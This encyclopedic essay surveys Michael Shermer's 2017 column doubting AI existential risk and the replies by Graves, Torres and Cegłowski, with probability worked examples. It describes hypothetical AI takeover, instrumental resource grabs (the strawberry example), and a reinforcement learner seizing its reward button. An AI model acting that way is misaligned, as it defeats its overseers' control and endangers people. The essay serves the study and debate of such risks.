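# Michael Shermer's "Apocalypse AI" column and the replies to it (2017)

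## What Shermer wrote and who answered him

"Apocalypse AI" is a one-page column that the American science writer Michael Shermer published in *Scientific American* in March 2017. Shermer argued that artificial intelligence (AI) is unlikely to destroy humanity, and that people will have plenty of time to build in safeguards. The online version, *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, has the same text under a more cautious title. It had appeared by 15 February, when the website Edge ran an extract.

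Shermer publishes *Skeptic*, a magazine whose usual subjects include UFOs, quack medicine and chemtrails. Later in 2017 he expanded the column's argument into a longer essay for *Skeptic*. The same issue included an opposing essay by Matthew Graves of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. In October Émile P. Torres answered Shermer in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Graves had by then replied to similar arguments that the web developer Maciej Cegłowski made in a talk in Zagreb in October 2016, so the exchange starts a few months before the column.

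All of these writers use the same few terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can solve problems across most fields about as well as a person can. A superintelligence is a machine far better than any human at nearly all intellectual work. An existential threat is something that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future, so a disaster that left survivors but no prospect of recovery would count. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend.

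### The warnings behind the column

Shermer opens with the concerns about AI voiced by SpaceX chief executive Elon Musk, the cosmologist Stephen Hawking and Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates. In 2014 Musk used Twitter to recommend *Superintelligence*, a new book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and called AI "Potentially more dangerous than nukes." Hawking told the BBC the same year that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Bostrom argues in the book that a machine much cleverer than people could by default cause an existential catastrophe, unless its makers first solve the problem of controlling it.

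By the autumn of 2016 AI researchers were disputing the book in public. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni wrote in *MIT Technology Review* that experts do not regard superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. His evidence was a survey in which 67.5 percent of respondents put superintelligence more than 25 years away. In the same magazine, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell objected in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Bostrom had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers about the danger. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out bad or catastrophic for humanity.

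The two surveys do not contradict each other, since a researcher can think superintelligence is far off and still think it dangerous. Russell held both views, and had answered "more than 25 years" to Etzioni's question. Dafoe and Russell also pointed out that Bostrom expressly declines to argue that a breakthrough is near. They added that the worry is much older than his book, and named Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky among those who had raised it.

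Official opinion was also unsettled when the column appeared. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* came out on 16 February, a day after the Edge extract. It cited a World Economic Forum report suggesting that it may be prudent to consider how an AGI might improve itself into a superintelligence. It also cited JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US Department of Defense and had called the supposed existential threats from AI "at best uninformed."

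### Paperclips and fast minds

Shermer criticizes two ideas. One is the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment that Bostrom described in his 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The paper covers benefits as well as dangers. In it, Bostrom called superintelligence the most important invention anyone would ever make and expected it to speed up progress in every science.

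In the thought experiment, somebody builds a very capable AI and gives it a single goal, to make paperclips. After using up the metal it was supplied with, it looks for more material, because more paperclips are still better by its only standard. Any atoms within reach will do, including those in human bodies. It converts the Earth into paperclip factories, and then growing regions of space. The machine never malfunctions or comes to hate anyone. Shermer grants this in his *Skeptic* essay, where he describes the AI in such stories as amoral rather than evil.

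Paperclips stand for any goal that leaves out most of what people care about, and a kinder-sounding goal can go wrong in the same way. LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* gives AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of a machine whose task is to increase the number of smiles, because smiles usually indicate happiness. Such a machine might rearrange everyone's face or fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces.

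Yudkowsky is also the source of the other idea, which concerns speed. He co-founded MIRI in 2000, under the name of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, as EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records. In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) asked why AI should climb all the way from the level of an amoeba to that of a "village idiot" and then stop at human genius. He added that the laws of physics would permit a brain that computes a million times as fast as a human one. The rest is division:

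- One year is 365.25 × 24 × 60 × 60 seconds, or about 31.6 million seconds.
- A mind running a million times faster gets through a year of thought in 31.6 million ÷ 1,000,000 seconds, or about 31.6 seconds.
- A thousand years of thought take about 31,600 seconds, or roughly eight and three-quarter hours.

Yudkowsky gives 31 seconds for the year and eight and a half hours for the millennium, both rounded down slightly. At the same rate, a week would allow about 19,000 years of thinking. Torres later used the method to calculate that a doctorate that takes a person over eight years would take a simulated human brain less than five minutes. That is also correct, since eight years come to about 250 seconds.

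The arithmetic is sound, but it supports less than Shermer takes from it. In the lines he quotes, Yudkowsky claims that such a brain is physically possible without shrinking, cooling or quantum computing, but not that anyone is about to build one. The figure also measures only speed. When Shermer repeats the passage in his *Skeptic* essay, *Why Artificial Intelligence is Not an Existential Threat* (2017), he calls it inconceivable how much "smarter" than a human such a computer would be. A mediocre chess player with a thousand years to think about each move would be formidable but might still be mediocre in some ways, and the calculation does not show which ones.

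### The column's four arguments

Having set out these ideas, Shermer gives four reasons for doubting them, and a conclusion:

- Every doomsday scenario needs a long series of conditions to hold, and the failure of any one of them would cancel the disaster.
- AI has developed much more slowly than people predicted, which leaves time to add checks at each stage.
- The scenarios often rest on a false analogy between natural and artificial intelligence, because they give machines a human urge to dominate.
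- A computer that "wants" something must have emotions, and it would then also be open to rewards and to punishment from people.
- Since predictions of apocalypse have so far had a success rate of zero and AI advances gradually, there is ample time to build fail-safe systems.

Shermer openly takes most of these arguments from others. The chain of conditions comes from Alan Winfield, a professor of electrical engineering in Bristol. Shermer quotes Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google, and Andrew Ng, then a vice president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, for the point about time. The remarks on domination come from the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, and those on emotion from the science writer Michael Chorost. Much of the column's interest is as a summary of the sceptical case as it stood in early 2017.

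The column also addresses little of Bostrom's own reasoning. A reader named John complained about this in the comments on the version on Shermer's website, titled *Apocalypse A.I.* John did not accept Bostrom's argument either, but thought Shermer had avoided it.

### The replies, in order

Cegłowski gave his talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, at Web Camp Zagreb on 29 October 2016. He begins with the physicists who checked, before the first atomic test in 1945, whether the bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. He lays out Bostrom's case as six premises and argues against it in many ways, mostly with jokes. In his version of the paperclip thought experiment, the machine becomes sentient and kills people for the iron in their blood.

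Cegłowski used jokes to make a complaint that Shermer does not make in the column. He thought the fear of superintelligence was distracting the technology industry from harms already under way, such as mass surveillance and the careless use of automated systems.

MIRI posted its reply to Cegłowski on 13 January 2017. The copy on MIRI's site has no byline, but in its February newsletter MIRI announced that Matthew Graves had joined as a staff writer and described the reply as his first piece for its blog. Graves had worked as a data scientist and holds a master's degree in operations research. In the reply, he was defending his own employer's mission.

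In MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, Graves sorts the talk into 22 objections, eleven to the argument and eleven to the people and culture around it, and addresses them one at a time. He answers the charge of distraction by saying that attention to one kind of AI danger will probably draw attention to the others, but he offers no evidence for this guess. More usefully, he ends with five propositions and says that he would be much more sympathetic to Cegłowski if he lost his own belief in any one of them.

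Shermer's column followed in February and March and does not mention Cegłowski. On 8 March, Skeptic (2017) featured Shermer on the same question in its weekly newsletter and listed issue 22.1 as its latest. Issue 22.2, which contains the longer essay, therefore came out after that date and before Torres's reply to the essay in October.

*Skeptic* ran a special section on AI in issue 22.2, with three essays. The table of contents lists Shermer's under the title "Is Artificial Intelligence an Existential Threat?", but the title on the essay itself is a flat denial, which Torres later criticised. Shermer begins by listing things people have called existential threats, from nuclear war and asteroids to Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump. He then divides the more excitable commentators on AI into utopians and dystopians.

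The computer scientist Peter Kassan wrote another of the three. Kassan (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Simulation, Not Synthesis*, distinguishes synthesis, which produces the real thing as a lamp produces real light, from simulation, which produces a likeness as artificial grass does, and he argues that AI research set out in 1956 to do the first and has mostly ended up doing the second. He does not think it impossible in principle to create intelligence artificially, but he suggests it may be so difficult as to be highly unlikely. (Kassan uses "AGI" for something better than human-level intelligence, so his use of the term does not match the one given above.)

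The remaining essay, *Why We Should Be Concerned About Artificial Superintelligence* (Graves, 2017), makes a general case for concern, though readers could understandably take it as a rebuttal of Shermer. Graves starts from the claim that the brain is a physical mechanism with nothing magical about it, so people can eventually build machines with the same abilities. He leaves open how hard this will be. He takes the brain as an upper limit on the difficulty and existing AI research as a lower one, and says the breakthroughs might be 15 years away, or 50, or more. Most of the essay deals with alignment. Graves argues that goals are hard to state precisely enough and hard to teach by example, and that researchers should start on the problem before they know what an AGI will look like.

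Graves names Shermer once, when he considers whether his own scenario is a chain of separate claims. He refers there to Shermer's essay "in this issue of Skeptic", not to the column. There is no sign that he set out to answer Shermer's other points, although some of what he wrote is relevant to them.

Torres did set out to answer Shermer, as well as the *Skeptic* essay. *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (Torres, 2017), published in the *Bulletin* on 24 October 2017, called the essay "a jumble of misconstrued ideas" and went through its claims about human-like machines, emotions and gradual progress. The tone is sharp, but the conclusion is fairly modest. Torres wrote that superintelligence may prove to be an over-hyped risk, but that nobody is in a position to assert that it is no threat.

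One of Torres's objections is to how Shermer divided people into dystopians and utopians. Shermer's dystopians include Bostrom, Russell and Yudkowsky, and his leading utopian is Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who predicts that accelerating technology will transform human life. Torres replied that Kurzweil has also voiced serious concern about superintelligence, and that the supposed dystopians have all described how an aligned superintelligence could make the world far better. Torres is right, and Dafoe and Russell had made the same point about Bostrom a year earlier, quoting his hope for "a compassionate and jubilant use of humanity's cosmic endowment." Shermer did write that most AI scientists belong to neither camp, but he was wrong to treat hope and fear as rival temperaments, because the people he named mostly hold that the outcome depends on whether alignment succeeds.

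Graves's essay, published online on 8 November 2017, two weeks after Torres's reply, ended the original exchange. Shermer has kept to his position since. In July 2024, after the release of ChatGPT, he published *When It Comes to AI, Think Protopia, Not Dystopia or Utopia* (2024), which reuses much of the 2017 essay, including several sentences Torres had attacked. It expands the column's four reasons to seven, under a new heading, "Why AI is Very Likely Not an Existential Threat." In both versions, Shermer calls Russell, who teaches at Berkeley, a "Cambridge University computer scientist." More recently, in Skeptic's *Are We Building a God?*, an interview with the author Robert Wright for Shermer's podcast, he was still asking why a superintelligence would ever seek power.

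## Long chains of conditions and the record of failed doomsday predictions

Shermer argues that an AI disaster would require a long chain of conditions to hold, and that past doomsday predictions have failed. Both arguments would work equally well against a warning about volcanoes or comets. Neither requires any knowledge of how AI works, which makes them easy to follow but limits what they can show. Torres did not address either argument. The replies come mainly from Graves and from a later dispute over a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI.

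### Winfield's five conditions

The chain of conditions comes from an article in the *Guardian* by Winfield (2014), *Artificial intelligence will not turn into a Frankenstein's monster*. In the passage that Shermer quotes, Winfield allows that there may be a problem if five things happen:

1. People succeed in building an AI equivalent to a human.
2. That AI acquires a full understanding of how it works.
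3. It then succeeds in improving itself into a superintelligence.
4. The superintelligence starts, by accident or malice, to consume resources.
5. People fail to pull the plug.

Winfield considered this improbable but not impossible. The *Guardian* summarized his article's advice as being that people need to be cautious but can maintain control.

The reasoning rests on the rule that a claim with several parts, all of which must be true, can't be likelier than any one of them. For two parts, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), which can't exceed P(A) because P(B given A) is at most 1. In his *Skeptic* essay, Graves illustrates the rule with an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. "Linda is a feminist bank teller" can't be likelier than "Linda is a bank teller", since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Many people choose the longer description because it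 fits the sketch of Linda that the experimenters gave them.

Graves adds an example from politics. A break in diplomatic relations between the United States and Russia within five years may sound unlikely, but it sounds more likely if the story begins with the Americans shooting down a Russian plane over Syria, even though that story requires an extra event. This point favours Shermer, because accounts of an AI takeover are often full of detail that makes them easier to picture but less likely to happen exactly as told. Cegłowski quotes one from Bostrom in which tiny factories all over the globe produce nerve gas or mosquito-like missiles.

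For five conditions, the rule multiplies five probabilities, each conditional on the earlier conditions having been met. If each probability is 50 percent, the chance of disaster is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. If each is 80 percent, the chance is 33 percent, and if each is 90 percent, it is 59 percent. Shermer gives no figure for any condition, and neither does Winfield in the lines Shermer quotes. Without figures, the length of the list cannot show that the disaster is improbable.

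People easily forget that each step's probability should be conditional on the earlier steps. It seems doubtful that an AI could redesign itself, but much less so if the AI already matches its designers and fully understands how it works. Anyone who estimates each "if" from today's standpoint and then multiplies will count the same doubt several times. A reader named Simon made a similar point in the comments on Shermer's website. He thought the first two conditions were effectively one, since it would be hard to hide an AI's own workings from it if it were as clever as a person. Using four steps instead of five raises the result from 3 percent to 6 percent.

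A bigger problem with the list is that at least two of its conditions may not be necessary, and Shermer's claim that a failure at any point would cancel the apocalypse is true only if they all are. One is full self-understanding. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, explains that engineers build a large language model by letting an algorithm adjust billions of numbers, and that nobody can read the model's behaviour from those numbers. Engineers have kept improving these models anyway, and an AI might do the same.

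Disaster may not require superintelligence either. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider a future in which millions of AIs of roughly human ability control much of the economy and many weapons systems, and end up in a destructive conflict with people. Winfield's list therefore describes only one route to disaster, and the total risk is at least the probability of that route.

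Winfield (2014) returned to the subject a few weeks later in *We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis*. He asked readers to imagine that somebody might invent faster-than-light travel within a century, and then to imagine every nightmare that could follow from its misuse. They would soon want to ban the research and forget about climate change. He is right that a frightening consequence is no evidence that its cause is likely. But the comparison is unfair in one respect, because physics gives strong reasons to think that nothing can travel faster than light, whereas human brains show that general intelligence is physically possible.

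### Many routes to one destination

Graves accepts the conjunction rule and agrees that his own argument fails if any link in it is wrong. He defends it by saying that he has argued about destinations, not pathways. A destination is disjunctive, meaning only one of the routes to it has to work. AGI might come from better algorithms, continued growth in hardware, or brain imaging good enough to let engineers copy what brains do.

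Suppose there are three independent routes to AGI, each with a 30 percent chance of success. The chance that all three fail is 0.7³, or 34 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 66 percent. If a common obstacle made the three routes succeed or fail together, the chance of reaching AGI would be only 30 percent.

This helps Graves less than it appears to, because a catastrophe also requires that the AGI be misaligned and that people then lose control of it. If each of those has a 50 percent chance, the total is 66% × 50% × 50%, or about 16 percent. That is roughly double the 7.5 percent for a single route to AGI, but the two further conditions still make catastrophe only a quarter as likely as AGI.

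Graves says the same reasoning applies to alignment, since many different mistaken goals could set a system against its operators. That is a reason to put the chance of misalignment above 50 percent, but misalignment is still a condition in the chain, and Graves himself allows that alignment may prove "unexpectedly easy".

The five propositions with which he closed his reply to Cegłowski also form a chain. In MIRI's response, he holds that:

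- a system can grow in power without growing in benevolence;
- more computational ability leads to more power;
- that ability can feed a loop of self-improvement, with doubling times closer to weeks than to years;
- there are strong economic incentives to build autonomous agents that maximize whatever objective they have;
- it is easier to build a general problem solver without empathy than with it.

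Graves does not say that his case needs all five claims to be true. Still, someone who gave each claim a 90 percent chance, conditional on the ones before it, should give all five together only a 59 percent chance. The claim about weeks is the most likely to be wrong because it is the most specific.

Shermer's argument shows that an AI catastrophe needs several things to go wrong, and Graves's reply shows that the arrival of AGI does not depend on one technical breakthrough. Neither of them worked out a probability. Showing that a catastrophe is improbable is also not enough to support the title of Shermer's *Skeptic* essay, because a 3 percent chance of the end of humanity would be a threat by any ordinary standard. Simon, the commenter, thought that even an improbable disaster on this scale justified some spending on alignment. Another reader, Bill Pennock, disagreed with him about the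 size of the chance, which nobody had estimated. Pennock replied that it was very low and that the safeguards were cheap.

### The same dispute after 2025

Many of the estimates published since then respond to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In a review of the book, Kraus finds that this conclusion depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system.

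Kraus also recalls that Yudkowsky once gave the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI. If that outcome depends on three uncertain steps, each needs an average probability of about 99.8 percent. The argument from long chains therefore makes near-certainty very hard to justify, though it cannot show that a disaster is improbable.

The book includes a long story about an AI named Sable that takes over the world, and Kraus objects to several of the conditions the story depends on: the company does no real safety testing, no country has meaningful AI regulation, and intelligence agencies blame Sable's cyberattacks on human hackers. Kraus calls these assumptions unrealistic today and even less plausible in a future with AI as capable as Sable. Conditions can also become more likely over time. Once a condition has been met, it no longer lowers the probability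 of the chain, so an estimate made in 2014 or 2017 would need redoing if the early steps came true.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimated the probability of every step: a 90 percent chance that people will build superintelligent agents, 30 percent that ordinary training will fail to align them, 30 percent that better methods will fail too, 40 percent that no alarming near miss will lead people to shut the technology down, and 80 percent that the AI could then kill or disempower everyone. The product is 2.6 percent.

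Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that this was an example of the "multiple stage fallacy". Yudkowsky had coined the term about ten years earlier for making almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into stages and doubting each one a little. Harms shows that the same method can also make humanity's survival look unlikely. To survive a century of superintelligence, humanity must survive 2026, then 2027, and so on. If the chance of surviving each year is 99 percent, the chance of lasting the whole century is only 37 percent. But this calculation assumes the same 1 percent risk every year, even though a world that had lived safely beside superintelligence until 2092 would have excellent reasons to expect to survive 2093.

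Harms also split the hopeful stage about near misses into five steps: the AI has to do something frightening, and people have to notice, band together against it, win, and then keep the technology banned more or less forever. If each step has an 80 percent chance, the chance of all five is 33 percent. A commenter objected that if doom requires many things to go wrong, we survive if just one of them goes right. The logic is correct, but Harms's point still holds because a single way of escaping may itself require a long chain of steps. The number of steps on each side also depends partly on how the person counting them divides up the scenario.

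Cappelen and colleagues list four ways humanity could survive, any one of which is enough: science never produces extremely powerful AI, governments ban it, its goals turn out to be compatible with human survival, or people can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. To estimate the risk, they ask how likely each safeguard is to fail if the earlier ones have already failed. They compare this to a castaway who might be rescued by either of two shipping companies and needs to know whether the second would send a boat if the first did not.

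Four safeguards that each work half the time leave a 6 percent chance of doom. Cappelen and colleagues argue that an optimist would have to be unreasonably confident to rule out any significant risk. That depends on what counts as significant. To get below 1 percent, each safeguard needs to work only about 68 percent of the time, which is a reasonable hope. The chance of doom also depends on whether the safeguards share weaknesses. In *What are the odds?* (2025), a commentary on their article, Grossi argues that for someone with no grounds to favour any outcome, the relations between the safeguards make doom likelier than it first appears. Grossi also separates risk, where odds can be calculated, from uncertainty, where there may be no sound basis for calculating them. If AI is a case of uncertainty, the 2.6 percent states one person's opinions precisely but does not measure the chance of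 doom.

### A success rate of zero

Shermer's other argument uses the record of past predictions rather than estimates. He writes that apocalyptic predictions have a "zero percent historical success rate", and he takes this as a reason to expect that there will be time for safeguards.

The record of human extinction predictions can only show zero successes, because nobody would be left to record one. People in a safe world would see that record, and so would the lucky survivors in a very dangerous one.

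In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) calculate how far this effect can distort a historical record. If a catastrophe happens in some period with probability P, and humanity survives it with probability Q, then by Bayes's rule survivors will find such a catastrophe in their past with probability PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ). In the paper's example, P is 50 percent and Q is 10 percent.

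In 200 worlds under those conditions, the catastrophe would strike 100, and people would survive in ten of those. Together with the 100 untouched worlds, that leaves 110 with historians, and only ten of them, or 9 percent, would have the catastrophe in their records. The true figure is 50 percent, so the records understate the danger by a factor of 5.5. This factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that historical estimates deserve no confidence for events certain to extinguish humanity.

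The paper by Ćirković and colleagues deals mainly with natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. It lists AI among the man-made dangers, about which they think deep history generally offers little evidence. The effect they describe removes a false reassurance but does not make any catastrophe likely, and other evidence can sometimes provide a better reassurance. For example, they cite work by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark on a possible collapse of the quantum vacuum, which would destroy the Earth completely. Bostrom and Tegmark used the ages of planets and the Earth's relatively late formation to show that such events happen less than once in a billion years within the volume of the Milky Way. No comparable estimate exists for AI, so the case has to rest on evidence about AI itself.

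Shermer can fairly count some failed doomsday predictions despite observation selection. If a preacher names a date for the end of the world and lives past it, the prediction was wrong. A disaster that permanently ruined civilization but left survivors would also appear in the historical record, and none does.

Few of the warnings Shermer lists are failed predictions. *Why Artificial Intelligence is Not an Existential Threat* opens with warnings about dangers including thermonuclear war, overpopulation, pandemics, biological weapons, nanotechnology and global warming. Most are claims about what could happen, with no date attached, and several of the dangers remain. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 percent a year from the first Soviet test in 1949 until Shermer's column in 2017, the chance of avoiding one for those 68 years would have been about 50 percent. The absence of nuclear war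 is therefore compatible with a serious danger. A global pandemic began three years after the column, although it came nowhere near ending humanity. Where a warning led people to act, it may have helped prevent the disaster.

The record of failed predictions is still a reason to be slower to trust the next person who says the end is near, because sincere people have often talked themselves and others into believing it. Cegłowski develops this argument much further than Shermer does.

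### The visitors in robes

Cegłowski distinguishes between the inside view, which judges a claim by its own arguments, and the outside view, which judges it by how similar claims and the people who made them have fared. In his example, people in robes and beads come to the door and say a UFO will visit the Earth in two years. After an hour of conversation, their case seems irrefutable. But they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and Cegłowski thinks this should outweigh anything they said.

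He has a personal reason for this position. When he lived in Vermont, he used to listen to a radio show about conspiracy theories while driving home at night, and sometimes pulled over under a streetlight because he was convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He concluded that he was very easily persuaded. He found the same worry in the blogger Scott Alexander, who as a young man believed one crank history after another until he noticed that they contradicted each other. Alexander stopped trusting his feeling of being convinced, and called this "epistemic learned helplessness".

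Cegłowski says the fear of superintelligence looks like a religion from the outside, and he calls it "Religion 2.0". It has an all-powerful being who may be God or the Devil, a demand to act at once, a need for money, and by his count four separate routes to immortality. He also distrusts people who feel sure of a preposterous conclusion after a long chain of abstract reasoning, whereas Winfield's complaint was about the argument itself. And he objects to multiplying enormous numbers by tiny probabilities, which makes even a minute chance of saving trillions of future lives outweigh malaria or poverty today. He had heard this kind of reasoning under communism, when a glorious future was the standard excuse for shortages.

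In MIRI's response, Graves argues that a good argument should work better against false claims than against true ones. Many people have wrongly believed that they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason lost. If the agronomist Norman Borlaug had predicted that he would save a billion lives, people taking the outside view would have dismissed him, since hardly anyone else in history has saved that many. Medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, and people can tell them apart only by examining the arguments and results.

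This is a sound objection to using the outside view alone, but Graves chose his examples from attempts that succeeded. Someone who bet against every would-be aviator before 1903 would have won almost every time. The outside view is usually right, but it reliably misses the exceptions. Graves accepts that this is tolerable when little is at stake in an experiment, and his main point is that missing an exception here could be fatal.

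Graves does not deal with Alexander's problem. He says that once he has heard a person's arguments, it no longer matters much whether the person looked like a crank. That is good advice for somebody who can tell strong arguments from weak ones, but Cegłowski complains that he often cannot. The Wright brothers could also settle the question by flying, whereas Graves concedes that existential risks leave people unusually dependent on abstract argument, where a persuasive mistake is hardest to catch.

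Cegłowski's opening story weakens his argument, however. The physicists who feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere were worried about a doomsday with no precedent. They assessed the danger by calculating whether fusing nitrogen nuclei could sustain a chain reaction, not by asking how earlier prophets had fared, and they found a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski explains that they could do this because the laws of nuclear reactions were fairly well understood, while the mind today is as mysterious as matter was to the alchemists. He may be right about the mind, but our ignorance would then be a reason to doubt confident reassurance as well as confident alarm.

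Shermer's complaint about tiny probabilities does fit some arguments for reducing existential risk. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* quotes one that assigns a 0.01 percent chance to a future with 10⁵² happy people, or 10⁴⁸ expected lives. On that estimate, cutting the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁰ adds 10²⁸ expected lives, more than enough to outweigh any ordinary good cause.

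Graves's case does not depend on anything like this. He writes in *Skeptic* that the aim is to assess hazards calmly and work on those that seem "sufficiently likely", and he never appeals to the size of the future population. The worked examples above do not rely on future people either. Even a 3 percent chance of killing the 8.3 billion people now alive amounts to about 250 million expected deaths.

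## Whether a machine needs feelings to want something

In this dispute, "want" has three meanings: feeling a desire, as a hungry person wants food; having a particular human drive, such as the urge to dominate rivals; and choosing actions by how well they serve a goal, whether or not the chooser feels anything. Shermer's third argument is about the urge to dominate, and his fourth is about feeling. The paperclip maximizer needs neither, because it only has to choose actions by how many paperclips they will produce.

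Yudkowsky and Soares describe a real machine of this kind in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched possible moves for ones that led to a win. In a game the year before, an early version gave up a pawn in what Kasparov called "a wonderful and extremely human move". Its programmers understood the code in detail, so they could be sure it had no passion for chess. A rising human player who lost all desire to win would play badly, but Deep Blue could play well without that desire.

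### The urge to dominate

Shermer's third argument is easier to judge when its steps are separate:

1. In AI disaster scenarios, machines set out to overthrow or rule people.
2. Natural selection gave people the urge to dominate, and that urge is not part of intelligence.
3. Programmers would have no reason to give it to a machine.
4. So a highly intelligent machine need not try to take over.

The second step comes from Pinker's (2015) short essay for Edge, *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*. Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal and says that the goals come from somewhere else: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." Shermer leaves this definition out of the column, although it is the best part of the argument. Shermer also writes that it is "equally possible" that AI will develop "along female lines", solving problems with no wish to dominate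 anyone. Pinker did not say how likely this was, and complained only that many prophets of doom never consider the possibility.

Pinker is probably right about where the human urge came from, but the first step of the argument is weak. Torres replied that writers on AI safety constantly warn against projecting human psychology onto machines, and worry partly because a mind built differently from ours might be impossible to predict. People who build a suburb destroy ant colonies without hating ants, because they have other plans for the land and far more power than the ants do. The analogy shows that destruction does not require hostility, but it does not show that a machine could manage without feelings, since the builders have feelings.

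Pinker himself opens *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) by quoting a scenario that fits Torres's description. It comes from "AI 2027", a forecast that Scott Alexander co-wrote. The forecast may be wrong, but the AI in it has no alpha-male psychology. It builds factories and solar panels around people for about three months, then kills them because they have become an impediment.

Graves agrees with Pinker that machines will probably lack human aggression and lust for power. He adds in his Skeptic essay that they will probably also lack the empathy, fairness and respect that restrain those drives in people.

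Graves attributes conflict to instrumental goals rather than to the urge to dominate that drives machines in films. An instrumental goal is something an agent seeks because it helps with another goal. Energy, materials and computing power help with almost any ambitious project, and their supply is limited. Graves argues that agents with different ambitious goals will therefore come into conflict unless they care about each other's welfare or are so evenly matched that trade benefits them more than force. This could happen even if Pinker's claim about natural selection is entirely true.

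In the 2015 essay, Pinker mentions the worry that a system might pursue one of its programmed goals, such as obtaining energy, at the expense of human safety. He answers that progress is slow and engineers will add safeguards as they go. That argument is about the pace of progress, and what he says about testosterone doesn't support it.

### One strawberry on a plate

The argument about resources applies to goals with no natural stopping point. Graves uses the example of a strawberry to explain why it is difficult for an engineer to avoid the problem by choosing a small goal.

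Suppose the task is to put a single strawberry on a plate and then stop. The engineers give the machine a score of 1 if the strawberry is on the plate and 0 if it is not, and they build the machine to choose the plan with the highest expected score. If the probability of success is p, the expected score is 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p), which is just p. Graves gives no figures, but some invented ones show how the machine would rank its options:

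- It puts the strawberry on the plate and stops. The chance of success is 99 percent, because its camera might be faulty.
- It does the same and then checks with another camera, which raises the chance to 99.9 percent.
- It does the same, then seizes the world's computers and simulates millions of ways in which it might be mistaken. The chance is now 99.9999 percent.

The machine takes over the computers, even though this raises its probability of success by less than one percentage point compared with stopping. Its score includes no penalty for the plan, so any gain is enough. Since the machine can never be completely certain about the strawberry, it always has some probability left to gain.

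One fix is to subtract a penalty for side effects. If stopping at once has an impact of one unit and seizing the computers has an impact of a million, then a penalty of one ten-millionth of a point per unit lowers the takeover's score by 0.1 points, which moves it to last place. But according to Graves, a useful definition of "impact" is very hard to find.

Another fix is to let the machine accept any plan above a threshold, say 95 percent. Researchers call such a machine a satisficer. But all three plans pass the threshold, and the rule doesn't favor the modest one. Graves points out that a satisficer might even write a program that maximizes, because that would be a very effective way to reach the threshold.

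The reasoning is sound for a machine that chooses plans by expected score and has nothing else in its score. Graves starts there because the standard mathematics of decision-making describes such agents, but this does not mean that engineers will build one.

### Rewards and punishments

Shermer's fourth argument takes up a single sentence in the column. The missing steps are in Slate's *Let Artificial Intelligence Evolve* (2016), the article by Chorost that he quotes:

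1. An AI cannot act against people unless it wants something.
2. Nothing can want anything unless it has feelings.
3. An AI with feelings would be open to reward and punishment, including punishment from people.
4. To survive in a world that people dominate, it would have to develop a moral sense.
5. So by the time it could think of covering the Earth with solar panels, it would know that this was wrong.

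Chorost supports the second step with AlphaGo, the Google program that had just beaten a champion at Go. He says it felt no pleasure in winning and could not decide that it would rather play chess. This is true, but AlphaGo still won, so the example shows a machine pursuing a goal very well without feelings, which is what Chorost needs to rule out.

Torres called this "perhaps the most egregious error" in Shermer's essay and offered several machines as counterexamples. A bulldozer with its throttle wedged forward by a shoe can wreck a city without feeling anything. A heat-seeking missile, an example Torres takes from the existential-risk scholar Olle Häggström, needs no emotions to hit its target. The missile is the better example because it corrects its course when the target moves. The bulldozer has no goal, and people can get out of its way. Yudkowsky and Soares reject a very similar comparison,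 of AI to a runaway lawnmower, because a capable AI would notice what was happening around it.

Pinker's theory of mind also counts against Chorost. In his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker explains purpose in terms of control, where a system acts to reduce the difference between the current state of the world and a goal state. Häggström's missile does that. Shermer therefore uses Chorost and Pinker to support neighbouring arguments even though they disagree about what wanting is, and his case depends on that point.

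Graves's essay contains an answer to the steps about punishment, although he does not mention Chorost. Engineers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and learns to prefer those that earn a reward. If a trainer raised a powerful AI this way, pressing a reward button whenever it behaved well, the system would learn only to get the button pressed, not to care about the trainer's satisfaction as the trainer intended. While the system was weak, cooperating would be the best way to get the reward. Once it was strong enough to take the button by force and press it constantly, doing so would earn more.

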